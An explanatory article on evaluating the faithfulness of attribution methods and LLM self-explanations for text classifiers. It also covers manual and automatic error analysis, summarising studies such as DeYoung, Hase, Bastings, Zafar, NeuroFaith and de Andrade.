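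A good score differs between classifiers, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words at random for comparison. On film reviews, using BERT with an LSTM on top, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME did much better, with 0.187 and 0.093, and attention and gradients also beat random scores on both measures. On a fact-checking dataset, however, attention had the same sufficiency as random scores (0.122), and gradients did slightly worse (0.136). On the film reviews, attention was the most plausible of the three methods, agreeing best with the words people had marked as evidence, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness, which is a measure of faithfulness.

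### Are the damaged texts a fair test?

Nobody writes "the casting was not bad the movie was", and the training data contained nothing like it. Researchers call such a text out-of-distribution. As with leave-one-out, part of the fall in probability may come from the broken grammar.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection needed a stronger argument. They pointed out that, for a single trained model, changing the words clearly causes the change in output. But people expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on texts unlike the training data, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

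Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score "horrible", one replaces it with the mask token and subtracts the new probability from the old. But the mask token was not in the dictionary, so the classifier never learned a sentiment for it. If "horrible" has a 0.95 probability of being negative and the mask token gets 0.90, "horrible" scores 0.05. In another training run, the mask token might get 0.20, and "horrible" would score 0.75, although the classifier had learned the same thing about the word.

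One solution is to train a new model on the damaged texts. In ROAR (remove and retrain), a procedure from image research, researchers remove the supposedly important parts of every example and train a new model on what is left. If the explanations are faithful, this model should perform worse than one trained after random removals. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and fixed a problem with duplicate evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an attribution may correctly highlight "great" because the model relies on it. But after "great" is masked, a new model can learn from "liked" and perform just as well, which makes the attribution look wrong. Their version recalculates the importance scores after each round of masking, so "liked" should be masked next.

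Madsen and colleagues applied the retraining test to eight datasets, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and an LSTM with attention. No attribution method was consistently the most faithful, and the ranking changed with both the dataset and the network. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and rarely justified the extra computation. On hospital notes about diabetes, gradients passed the test only when they were recalculated after each round. Retraining produces a different model at every step, and the test measures a method's performance over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation of one decision by an existing classifier is correct.

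Another solution is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) introduces a similar method for RoBERTa, called *masked fine-tuning*, which did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. According to a statistical test, masked texts were no longer out-of-distribution for the resulting models. One can then measure the faithfulness of a single explanation without retraining the classifier, but only if its developers trained it this way.

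Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency, to see how well an explanation could score on each measure. They gave every method the same computing budget. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients consistently beat a random search, and only a more systematic search of their own design did. A random search is a rather low standard for popular methods, but a search can do well on these measures simply because it optimises them.

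A fair comparison also has to control how much of the text is kept. Some newer measures avoid a sharp cut-off by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods that give higher scores overall. Suppose one method scores four words 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.6 words on average and the second only 1.0, so the first has an advantage when the test measures how well the remaining words preserve the output.

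Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ in a text of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. These scores also keep 1.6 words on average and leave the ranking unchanged. On Llama and Mistral language models, no attribution method dominated on the corrected version of sufficiency. A gradient-based method that Huang and Chan designed did well on the corrected version of comprehensiveness.

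### The result depends on how one removes the words

None of this helps someone who has to audit a classifier without changing it. For that case, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) either deletes words from the text or replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, after screening out those that signal a label. The replacement method, called retrieval infill, preserves the text's length, but the new words may still carry some evidence for a label.

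Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with a score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", and deleting everything else gives a score of 0.72. The two words therefore preserve

$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}=0.79$$

of the evidence for the label. With infill, the model receives "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61, so the same two words preserve only 0.39. Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and here it is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. DeYoung and colleagues had also reported results for random scores, but only as averages for a whole dataset, without a statistical test.

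Basu and Chakraborty tested seven open language models, with up to eight billion parameters, on four English datasets. They took a win rate of at least 55% as evidence of faithfulness. For attention-based explanations, the verdict depended on how words were removed in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The win rate differed most for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen on the same dataset, both rates were about 77%.

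Deletion usually gave higher win rates than infill on short texts, but infill mostly gave higher ones on full-length IMDB reviews. Llama-3.2's win rate on these reviews was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. The test keeps only a fifth of the tokens, so deletion probably damages a long review too badly for the model to make much use of the remaining words, whichever ones are kept.

With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random words, with win rates below 50%. Most of the 18 used gradients, which sometimes gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, which is close to chance, but the lowest was 29.5%. For the three models that Basu and Chakraborty checked on e-SNLI, there was almost no correlation between an explanation's win rate and how well it matched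 the words people had marked (below 0.04 in absolute value for each model).

A study of legal documents shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in these measures. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) asked whether trying to reduce a classifier's bias also changes how faithful its explanations are. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal English, to identify which human-rights articles were at issue in European Court of Human Rights cases. In some runs, they added a penalty that pushed apart the vectors of opposites related to warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people stereotype social groups.

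The penalty did not make the classifier fairer, as differences in its predictions between groups hardly changed. Its F1 score fell from 0.670 to 0.656, within the normal variation between runs. But the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse in all five runs. When El Kacemi and colleagues kept the top 5% of tokens, the sufficiency score, where lower is better, rose from 0.128 to 0.170. The trend was the same for integrated gradients. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect, so the penalty itself was the cause, not the stereotypes it targeted. An auditor who saw only the explanation scores might have concluded that the debiasing had an important effect.

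It is less certain that the explanations actually became less faithful. The test replaces at least 90% of each document with mask tokens, and the penalty may only have changed how the classifier responds to masks. Suspiciously, without the penalty, keeping 10% of the tokens gave almost the same sufficiency as keeping 1% (0.128 and 0.129). If the highlighted words mattered much, keeping ten times as many should have brought the prediction closer to the original. El Kacemi and colleagues leave the question to future work with measures that don't use masks.

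### Planting a shortcut

Knowing in advance which words the classifier relied on would remove the uncertainty. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) arranged this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts in the training data. Similar shortcuts occur in real data. Earlier research found that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of the review.

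They invented tokens that didn't occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1", and made three kinds of shortcut from them:

- *Single token*: "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- *Token in context*: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

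To build the training set, they copied some of the original texts, inserted the special tokens at random positions and labelled the copies according to the shortcut. This made each dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that involve more than one token, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not use the presence of a special token alone as a signal.

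They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On a test set in which only the shortcut predicted the label, models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for models trained on the original data. The planted tokens must therefore decide these predictions, and a faithful attribution should rank them highest. *Precision* is the share of planted tokens ranked at the top, meaning first place for one token and the first two places for a pair.

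The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2, followed by the lowest precision across all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset. The other datasets were IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Lowest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
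| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The crudest method, taking the length of each token's gradient, clearly performed best. This length measures how sensitive the output is to the token. Some researchers had dismissed it because it is never negative and so cannot show whether a word counts for or against the label. Averaging the gradient's coordinates instead lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients has mathematical guarantees, but it did poorly with the zero baseline that its inventors recommend for text. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference with that baseline.

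These results don't carry over to other networks. On an LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time, whereas the length of the gradient found only about half of the tokens in most two-token shortcuts. Even on the same network, a method that worked for a single token could fail for a pair. On IMDB, the precision of gradient times input on the LSTM dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut required a second token.

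A planted token is an easy target because it completely determines the label and occurs nowhere else. Madsen and colleagues consider this kind of test the most valid of the alternatives to their own, but they warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without the shortcut. A method that fails to find "#0" is unlikely to be reliable on subtler evidence, but finding it shows only that the method can detect a decisive word, not that it divides credit correctly among the words of an ordinary review. Bastings and colleagues say that highlighting would not help much with more abstract shortcuts. A person looking at a dozen highlights would struggle to notice even a simple rule about grammar and position.

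### Retrained and untrained models

One can also keep the text the same and change the model. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pre-trained encoder. The two classifiers in each pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. Zafar and colleagues compared the classifiers' explanations for those texts and expected them to match.

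They also replaced the top layers of a trained classifier with random ones and called the resulting model untrained, although the encoder underneath kept its weights. This model's explanations should have little in common with those of the trained classifier.

The overlap between two explanations is the number of tokens in the top quarter of both, divided by the number in the top quarter of either. For a text of 16 tokens, each top quarter has four tokens. If the two sets share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. The table gives averages over four datasets and four encoders. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

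| Method | Two equivalent models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For the gradient methods, explanations from two equivalent classifiers were hardly more alike than explanations from a trained and an untrained one. SHAP explanations were more alike for equivalent classifiers than for a trained and an untrained one, but still far from identical.

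Two trained copies of a classifier could have different explanations that are both faithful. When a review praises a film in several ways, one copy may rely on "wonderful" and the other on "moving", and both will label the review positive. Zafar and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible cause of differing explanations. Because an explanation describes only one trained copy, a company that retrains its model cannot assume that earlier explanations still apply.

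Results on the untrained models also show a weakness in tests that remove words. Zafar and colleagues masked tokens in order of importance and recorded what percentage they had to mask before the label changed. For a trained BERT classifier on SST-2, this was 22% with SHAP, 38% with integrated gradients and 61% in random order. On the untrained classifier, every method still beat random order, and SHAP needed only about half as many tokens. An attribution may correctly describe what a classifier with random top layers computes, but a good result on this test doesn't show that the highlighted words matter because of anything the classifier learned about sentiment. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend also running the test on an untrained model as a baseline.

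### When attribution methods agree or disagree

Users who have no such test sometimes run several methods and look for agreement, but often they don't find it. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier associates certain names with praise would not know what to conclude. This disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may be measuring different things, as they did with "not bad", but it does mean that the developer cannot answer the question from a single highlighted text.

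Explanation methods can also agree and still be wrong, because methods that share the same mathematics can share the same mistakes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on features inside a language model instead of words. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as praise. This autoencoder had 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

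SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input each scored how much these features contributed to the predictions of probes trained to classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. With a linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so their perfect agreement is not evidence that they are right. With a small neural network as the probe, the rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

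Xie and Al-Moubayed tested what the features did by strengthening each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measuring how far this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For the neural-network probe, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of this effect at only 0.28, and scores from gradient times input at 0.20, which was not statistically significant. None of the three methods reliably predicted which word strengthening a feature would favour. The methods agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects.

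The comparison is harder on the three methods than it looks, because the scores explain the probe, while the effects are those of GPT-2 itself. An attribution could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still fail to predict the effects if the probe used information that GPT-2 does not use. The result is therefore better evidence against treating agreement as confirmation than against any of the methods. It also comes from one small model, one layer and one task.

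Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment in known places, and checked whether the methods gave high scores to the features that the edits had affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but just 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. A possible reason is that a deletion causes small changes in many features, none large enough to stand out. This means that attributions are better at identifying evidence that is present than evidence that is missing.

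### Explanations in the model's own words

When a language model acts as the classifier, a user can simply ask it why it chose a label. The answer may be easy to read, but one cannot check it by deleting the highlighted words, because there are none. As Sun notes, free-text explanations need not use the words of the input at all. Researchers have had to devise other tests, and Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, describe three:

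- *Edit the input.* A second model changes the text so that the classifier's label changes, and the classifier then has to explain its new label. If the explanation doesn't mention the edit, the test counts it as unfaithful.
- *Compare attributions.* One calculates which parts of the input contributed to the label and which contributed to the explanation. The more similar they are, the more faithful the explanation is supposed to be.
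- *Make the model forget.* One alters the model's parameters to remove the knowledge stated in its reasoning. If its prediction changes, the reasoning was probably important.

The first two tests have gaps. After an edit, the classifier may base its new label on a different part of the text, and a correct explanation would then fail the test. Comparing attributions ignores what the explanation says. The explanations "The reviewer loved this horrible movie" and "The reviewer hated this horrible movie" might both draw on the word "horrible", just as the label did. For this reason, critics have said that such tests measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanations are faithful.

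NeuroFaith, the method of Bhan and colleagues, tests the content of the explanation against the model's internal vectors. For classification it has three steps:

1. A separate language model reads the explanation and lists the concepts it gives as reasons, choosing from a fixed set for the task.
2. For each concept, the researchers take the average internal vector of texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They then remove this difference from the classifier's vectors, a little at a time, and see how the probability of the label responds. A concept without a statistically reliable effect scores zero.
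3. The faithfulness score is the share of the listed concepts that influenced the label.

For example, suppose an explanation for labelling an article as business news mentions companies and stock prices. If removing "companies" affects the label but removing "stock prices" does not, the score is 50%.

Bhan and colleagues tried this on four open language models, using news articles and legal provisions. The table gives average faithfulness scores separately for correct and incorrect labels.

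| Model | News, label correct | News, label incorrect | Legal, label correct | Legal, label incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2, 27 billion | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations were more faithful for correct labels than for wrong ones in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference was usually small, so an unfaithful explanation is not a reliable sign of a wrong label. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The largest Gemma model scored well below the middle one on news, and on legal texts barely half of the reasons it gave for its correct labels had any measurable influence. Some unfaithful explanations mentioned business when the label was world news, or world news when the label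 was business.

A score of 100% doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because the test checks only the reasons included in the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative mainly because of the word "casting", and slightly because of its harsh tone. An explanation that mentions only the tone would score 100% despite omitting the shortcut. The test also covers only listed concepts that a simple probe can detect in the model's vectors. It requires access to those vectors, which companies that sell language models as a service rarely provide.

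Bhan and colleagues also found that a simple probe could pick out unfaithful explanations from the internal vectors alone, with F1 scores between 61% and 75%. On questions that require two steps of reasoning, they used the same information to steer the Gemma models towards more faithful explanations, but this corrected only 9 to 11% of the unfaithful ones.

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, researchers can test that reasoning by removing steps and measuring the effect. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates on such reasoning, using ten large models. They counted a comprehensiveness of at least 0.5 as a pass, and the two measures gave different results in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, comprehensiveness was high but the win rate was not. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on sentiment classification, comprehensiveness was 0.86,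 but the chosen steps beat random selections only 20% of the time. Removing almost any part of the reasoning lowered the model's confidence, so the drop did not show which steps had led to the label.

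## What does reading a classifier's errors by hand reveal?

Reading a classifier's errors by hand can show a developer what kinds of text it usually gets wrong, which a faithful explanation of one decision doesn't. The developer collects the errors, reads them and sorts them into categories such as sarcasm or negation. This is slow and depends on judgement, but it can uncover problems nobody thought to test for, including mistakes in the gold labels.

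### From a confusion matrix to a list of categories

The usual starting point is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each gold label received each predicted label. Preda, Baltazar and colleagues, in *Decomposing Complex Text Classification Tasks through Error Analysis*, trained several transformers to find paragraphs in genocide trials where a witness describes violence they suffered or saw. The published precision and recall are enough to work out the counts for three of them:

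| Pre-training | Accuracy | Accounts missed, of 155 | Other paragraphs flagged, of 288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.8% | 20 | 43 |
| Legal documents | 85.8% | 15 | 48 |
| Product reviews | 83.3% | 9 | 65 |

The first two models have the same accuracy but make different errors. The least accurate model misses the fewest accounts, so a historian who wants every testimony might reasonably choose it. Even a very accurate model can make mostly one kind of error. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports only 14 errors in 1,454 examples for a language model that identified evaluative uses of the verb "consider". But 11 of the 14 were false positives and only three were missed uses, so a count of these uses would be eight too high.

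The matrix shows the direction of the errors but not their cause. When Preda and colleagues read the mistakes of a simple word-counting classifier, they found that it had flagged a painter's account of another man's torture and missed a witness who mourned their children without using violent words. They concluded that the classifier lacked context, and looked for transformers pre-trained on related material. The best one, which had learned to detect disturbing posts on Reddit, had an F1 score of 0.820 against 0.811 for ordinary BERT, a gain too small to confirm that a lack of context had caused the errors.

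A more systematic analysis draws a random sample of errors, so that the striking ones don't dominate, and uses a written list of categories tried out on other texts first. Several annotators then work independently, and the researchers report how often they agreed as well as how many errors fell into each category. Raw agreement can be misleading when one category is very common. Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, use to compare human coders, corrects for this:

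$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how common each label is. Suppose two annotators each blame the model for 90% of errors and the gold label for 10%. By chance, they would disagree on 18% of texts. If they actually disagree on 10%, raw agreement is 90%, but alpha is only 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44.

### Reviews that every classifier got wrong

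De Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) give a detailed example of such an analysis in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*. They fine-tuned BERT to label reviews positive or negative on Amazon product reviews and two collections of film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie. They then gave BERT's CLS vectors to four other kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. All four did about as well as BERT's own output layer, with F1 scores of about 94 on Amazon, 87 on PangMovie and 89 on VaderMovie.

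Every classifier failed on 216 reviews from Amazon, 120 from PangMovie and 85 from VaderMovie, and the researchers drew 60 at random from each group. The classifiers all used the same BERT vectors, so they were likely to fail on the same reviews. These reviews are the hardest for those vectors, but not necessarily for other models.

Eight people judged the sample, four with a background in computer science and four in linguistics. Two from each field read every review, along with its gold label and the classifier's label. They first answered who had misclassified the text: the model, a human, or "I don't know". Then they chose one reason:

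- *Sarcasm*, which also covered humour and metaphor, as in "Final verdict: you've seen it all before."
- *Ambivalence*, where praise and complaint balance, as in "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap".
- *Lack of textual cues*, where the review is too short or vague to show an opinion.
- *Incorrect prediction despite available textual cues*.
- *Incorrect label in the dataset*, as with "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months", which had a positive gold label.
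- *None of the above*.

The fourth reason was only that the model should have known better, so in a second round the judges sorted the 52 reviews in that group by linguistic phenomenon. The ten categories were contrast, comparison, negation, idiom, modality ("should have"), amplifiers ("too", "very"), reducers ("kind of"), non-standard spelling, new words and world knowledge. The last category included a film review that called Jean-Luc Godard the "Granddad of Le Nouvelle Vague", since a reader has to know who Godard is.

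| | Amazon | PangMovie | VaderMovie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at fault | 50% | 65% | almost 80% |
| Gold label at fault | 33% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrong despite available cues | 25% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Reviews in the second round | 14 | 16 | 22 |
| Main phenomena in that round | comparison and contrast (54.6% together), then negation | idioms and new words (37.6% together), the rest widely spread | world knowledge (a third), then amplifiers |

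On Amazon, the most common reason was ambivalence, at 30% in the paper's results but 40% in its introduction. Sarcasm was rare there, but it was the most common specific reason in VaderMovie and came just behind ambivalence in PangMovie. This difference between products and films seems plausible, because product reviews tend to list good and bad features, while film critics often write figuratively.

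The 33% for wrong labels is a share of the hardest errors, not of all Amazon labels. The researchers also took these labels from star ratings rather than from annotators reading the text. They treated one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, so a "wrong" label may mean that a customer clicked the wrong star, or liked the product for reasons the review doesn't mention. When the judges had to give a reason, they chose "incorrect label" for only 13 of the 20 Amazon reviews for which they blamed a human, seven of the ten for PangMovie and one of the four for VaderMovie. Counting only these cases, about 22% of the sampled errors for Amazon, 12% for PangMovie and 2% for VaderMovie came from plainly wrong labels.

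### How far can one trust the categories?

A share of 33% in a sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The difference in wrong labels between Amazon and VaderMovie is probably not due to chance, but the second-round results are much less certain. The 54.6% for comparison and contrast represents fewer than eight reviews.

The agreement figures are also weaker than they look. De Andrade and colleagues counted a consensus whenever one answer had more votes than any other, so two votes out of four were enough if the other two judges disagreed with each other. The judges reached consensus on at least 86.7% of reviews for the first question, at least 81.7% for the second, and 86.5% in the second round. But four people choosing answers at random would also reach consensus by this rule 78% of the time on the first question, which had three options, and 65% of the time on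 the second, which had six.

The votes themselves were more convincing. On the first question, all four judges gave the same answer for 33 of the 60 Amazon reviews, compared with about two expected by chance. Two judges of the same Amazon review agreed 74% of the time. The judges' backgrounds made little difference. All four agreed on the reasons less often, especially for film reviews, so the evidence about who was at fault is firmer than the evidence for the list of causes.

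Even if all the judges agreed on a category for an error, the category would describe the text and not necessarily the cause of the error. They might accurately put "Uneven, self-conscious but often hilarious spoof" under contrast, but the classifier may simply have given "uneven" and "self-conscious" too much weight. In that case, it would make the same mistake if a full stop replaced the conjunction. To find out, one has to change the sentence and run the classifier again, ideally with sentences built for the purpose. One also has to know how often the classifier is right about sentences with a contrast. If contrasts are just as common among its correct predictions, they are probably not what makes a review hard.

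### What an older study found about negation

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, made this comparison for negation. They tested BERT, two LSTM-based networks and a bag-of-words classifier on six English datasets, including tweets, news, and hotel and film reviews. All four systems failed on 1,113 sentences. They judged the gold labels of 277 of these, about a quarter, to be wrong and kept the other 836 as a test set.

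They could assign a sentence to several categories, unlike the judges in the later study. Wrong labels were the largest category, followed by sentences with no sentiment (214), mixed opinions (185), and non-standard spelling and hashtags (180). Another 132 sentences involved idioms, 97 negation, and 58 sarcasm or irony, with some sentences counted in more than one category. Nearly a third of the mixed-opinion sentences contained a "but" clause.

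In both studies, wrong labels and mixed opinions account for many of the hardest errors. The exact ranking of error categories is less informative because it depends on the data. Hashtags would hardly appear in it without the tweets, and combining six datasets may have hidden differences like the one de Andrade and colleagues found between products and films. Barnes and colleagues also reported no measure of agreement between annotators.

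In their analysis of negation, no particular negation word stood out as difficult, and the distance between the negation and the word it affected was nearly the same in errors (2.7 tokens) and correct predictions (2.5). The large difference was in whether the negation applied to the words that expressed the sentiment. It did not in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. Counting the 97 negation errors could not have revealed this pattern, which suggests that the systems had learned to ignore most negations, a strategy that fails when a negation reverses the opinion.

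They also tried to reduce these errors by fine-tuning BERT on 155,019 phrases instead of 8,544 sentences, using the Stanford film-review data's labels for every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. On the set of difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% for those with negation and from 13.9% to 31.9% for those with amplifiers, but it fell slightly for irony. These figures overstate the gains, because the original BERT model had by definition failed on every film-review sentence in the set, and a retrained one could only do better there. The contrast between the categories is more useful, and suggests that training on short phrases helps when one word modifies another but does little for irony.

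### Which errors have language models outgrown?

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide whether a sentence argues for a position, against it or neither, on topics such as nuclear energy and the death penalty. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 78.0% of the time. The study also sorted the errors of GPT-5.2 and two open models into categories. The largest by far was contrast, with about 6,876 errors in sentences containing words such as "but" or "although". Sentences with several negations accounted for only 154.

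According to Pietroń and colleagues, the models often relied on the clause before the contrast word and gave too little weight to the conclusion after it. This fits some of their examples. But in 4,342 of the 6,876 cases, the gold label was "no argument" and the model predicted one. Relying on the wrong clause doesn't easily explain these errors, because neither clause should contain an argument. The topic may have mattered more. On the death penalty, 43.2% of errors were neutral sentences classified as opposition, while on marijuana the most common error was classifying neutral sentences as support.

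In 2,030 cases, the models treated a statistic or research finding as neutral information when the writer was using it to make a point. About 1,222 of these errors came from gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, rarely made this mistake, but contrast remained a main source of errors for all three models.

It is harder to say whether sarcasm has become less of a problem. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) examined the 68 texts that every model used without task-specific training got wrong. It attributed only three of these errors to figurative language, 41 to annotators' differing perceptions of emotion, and 15 to "polar facts", such as "this doesn't work", which describe something undesirable in a neutral tone. But programmers' comments probably contain less irony than film reviews, and the generative model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already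 old. *Sarc7* (2025) also used models that have since been replaced, and set them a harder task, naming the type of sarcasm. With the better of two prompts, they identified deadpan sarcasm 50% of the time, close to the human 55%, but brooding sarcasm only 9%, against 39% for people.

### Wrong labels and labels with no right answer

As classifiers improve, wrong labels make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Suppose 20 labels in a test set of 1,000 are wrong, and a classifier gets all 20 of those texts right. If it also makes 180 real mistakes, the wrong labels account for 10% of its apparent errors. If a better classifier makes only 20 real mistakes, they account for half. *Stands to Reason* (2025) describes this pattern in idiom detection, where annotators accepted a large proportion of the bigger models' "incorrect" answers as valid. The doubtful labels stood out because the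 models made so few other mistakes, not because the datasets were unusually bad. *GLiGuard* (2026), on a classifier that screens prompts for harmful content, also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels.

It is uncertain how much correcting wrong gold labels changes a model's score. Pietroń and colleagues had one person relabel the 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the gold label. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline, but judged 355 (80.3%) to be real model errors and sided with the model on the other 87. With these corrections, the model's accuracy on the full 2,000 sentences rises from about 78% to 82%. But relabeling just the disagreements can only raise the score, because nobody checked whether some answers counted as correct had matched a wrong label.

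When a model disagrees with the gold label on a borderline text, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text and the labelling rules may allow more than one answer. To look for evidence of the last possibility, Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three doctoral students label the same texts from 14 political science studies. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the students and between students and models, so part of the disagreement came from the instructions.

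An ambivalent review may have no correct label, "positive" or "negative," until someone decides how to weigh praise against complaint. An error analysis should count such texts separately instead of attributing the error to the model or the annotator. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review, then revising the annotation instructions where those texts expose a gap.

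Ambiguity doesn't explain every error. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude-4 and other models failed to apply most of the categories correctly, even though the test included only comments on which human annotators agreed almost completely. GPT, for instance, assigned a category to every comment containing "vulnerable", much as the word counter had flagged any testimony that mentioned torture.

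## Can errors be grouped and described automatically?

A list of error categories, such as negation or sarcasm, doesn't show how often the classifier succeeds on the same kinds of text. Software can easily check this by counting. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 reviews, and 200 of the reviews contain "but". If 50 of the misclassified reviews contain "but", the error rate is 25% with the word (50 of 200) and 6.25% without it (50 of 800), so the word is a good clue to the errors. If only 20 of them contain "but", the error rate is 10% both with the word (20 of 200) and without it (80 of 800). The word is then no clue, though someone reading only the errors would see it in one in five and might suspect that contrast is the problem.

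An *error slice* is a describable group of inputs on which the classifier errs much more often than elsewhere. Let $D$ be all the test texts, $S$ the texts in $D$ that fit a description, and $\text{err}$ the share of wrong predictions. Then $S$ is an error slice if

$$\text{err}(S)-\text{err}(D)>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest gap worth acting on. When 50 errors contain "but", the gap is 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, accept any gap above zero, so "but" would qualify. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a study of image recognition, mainly use a threshold of 20 points, so it would not.

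The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. If the errors had nothing to do with "but", about 20 of the 100 would contain it, give or take four, so 50 is far more than expected. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance. But a program that tests 5,000 words at the 1% level may flag around 50 of them by chance alone, so it needs a further safeguard against false positives.

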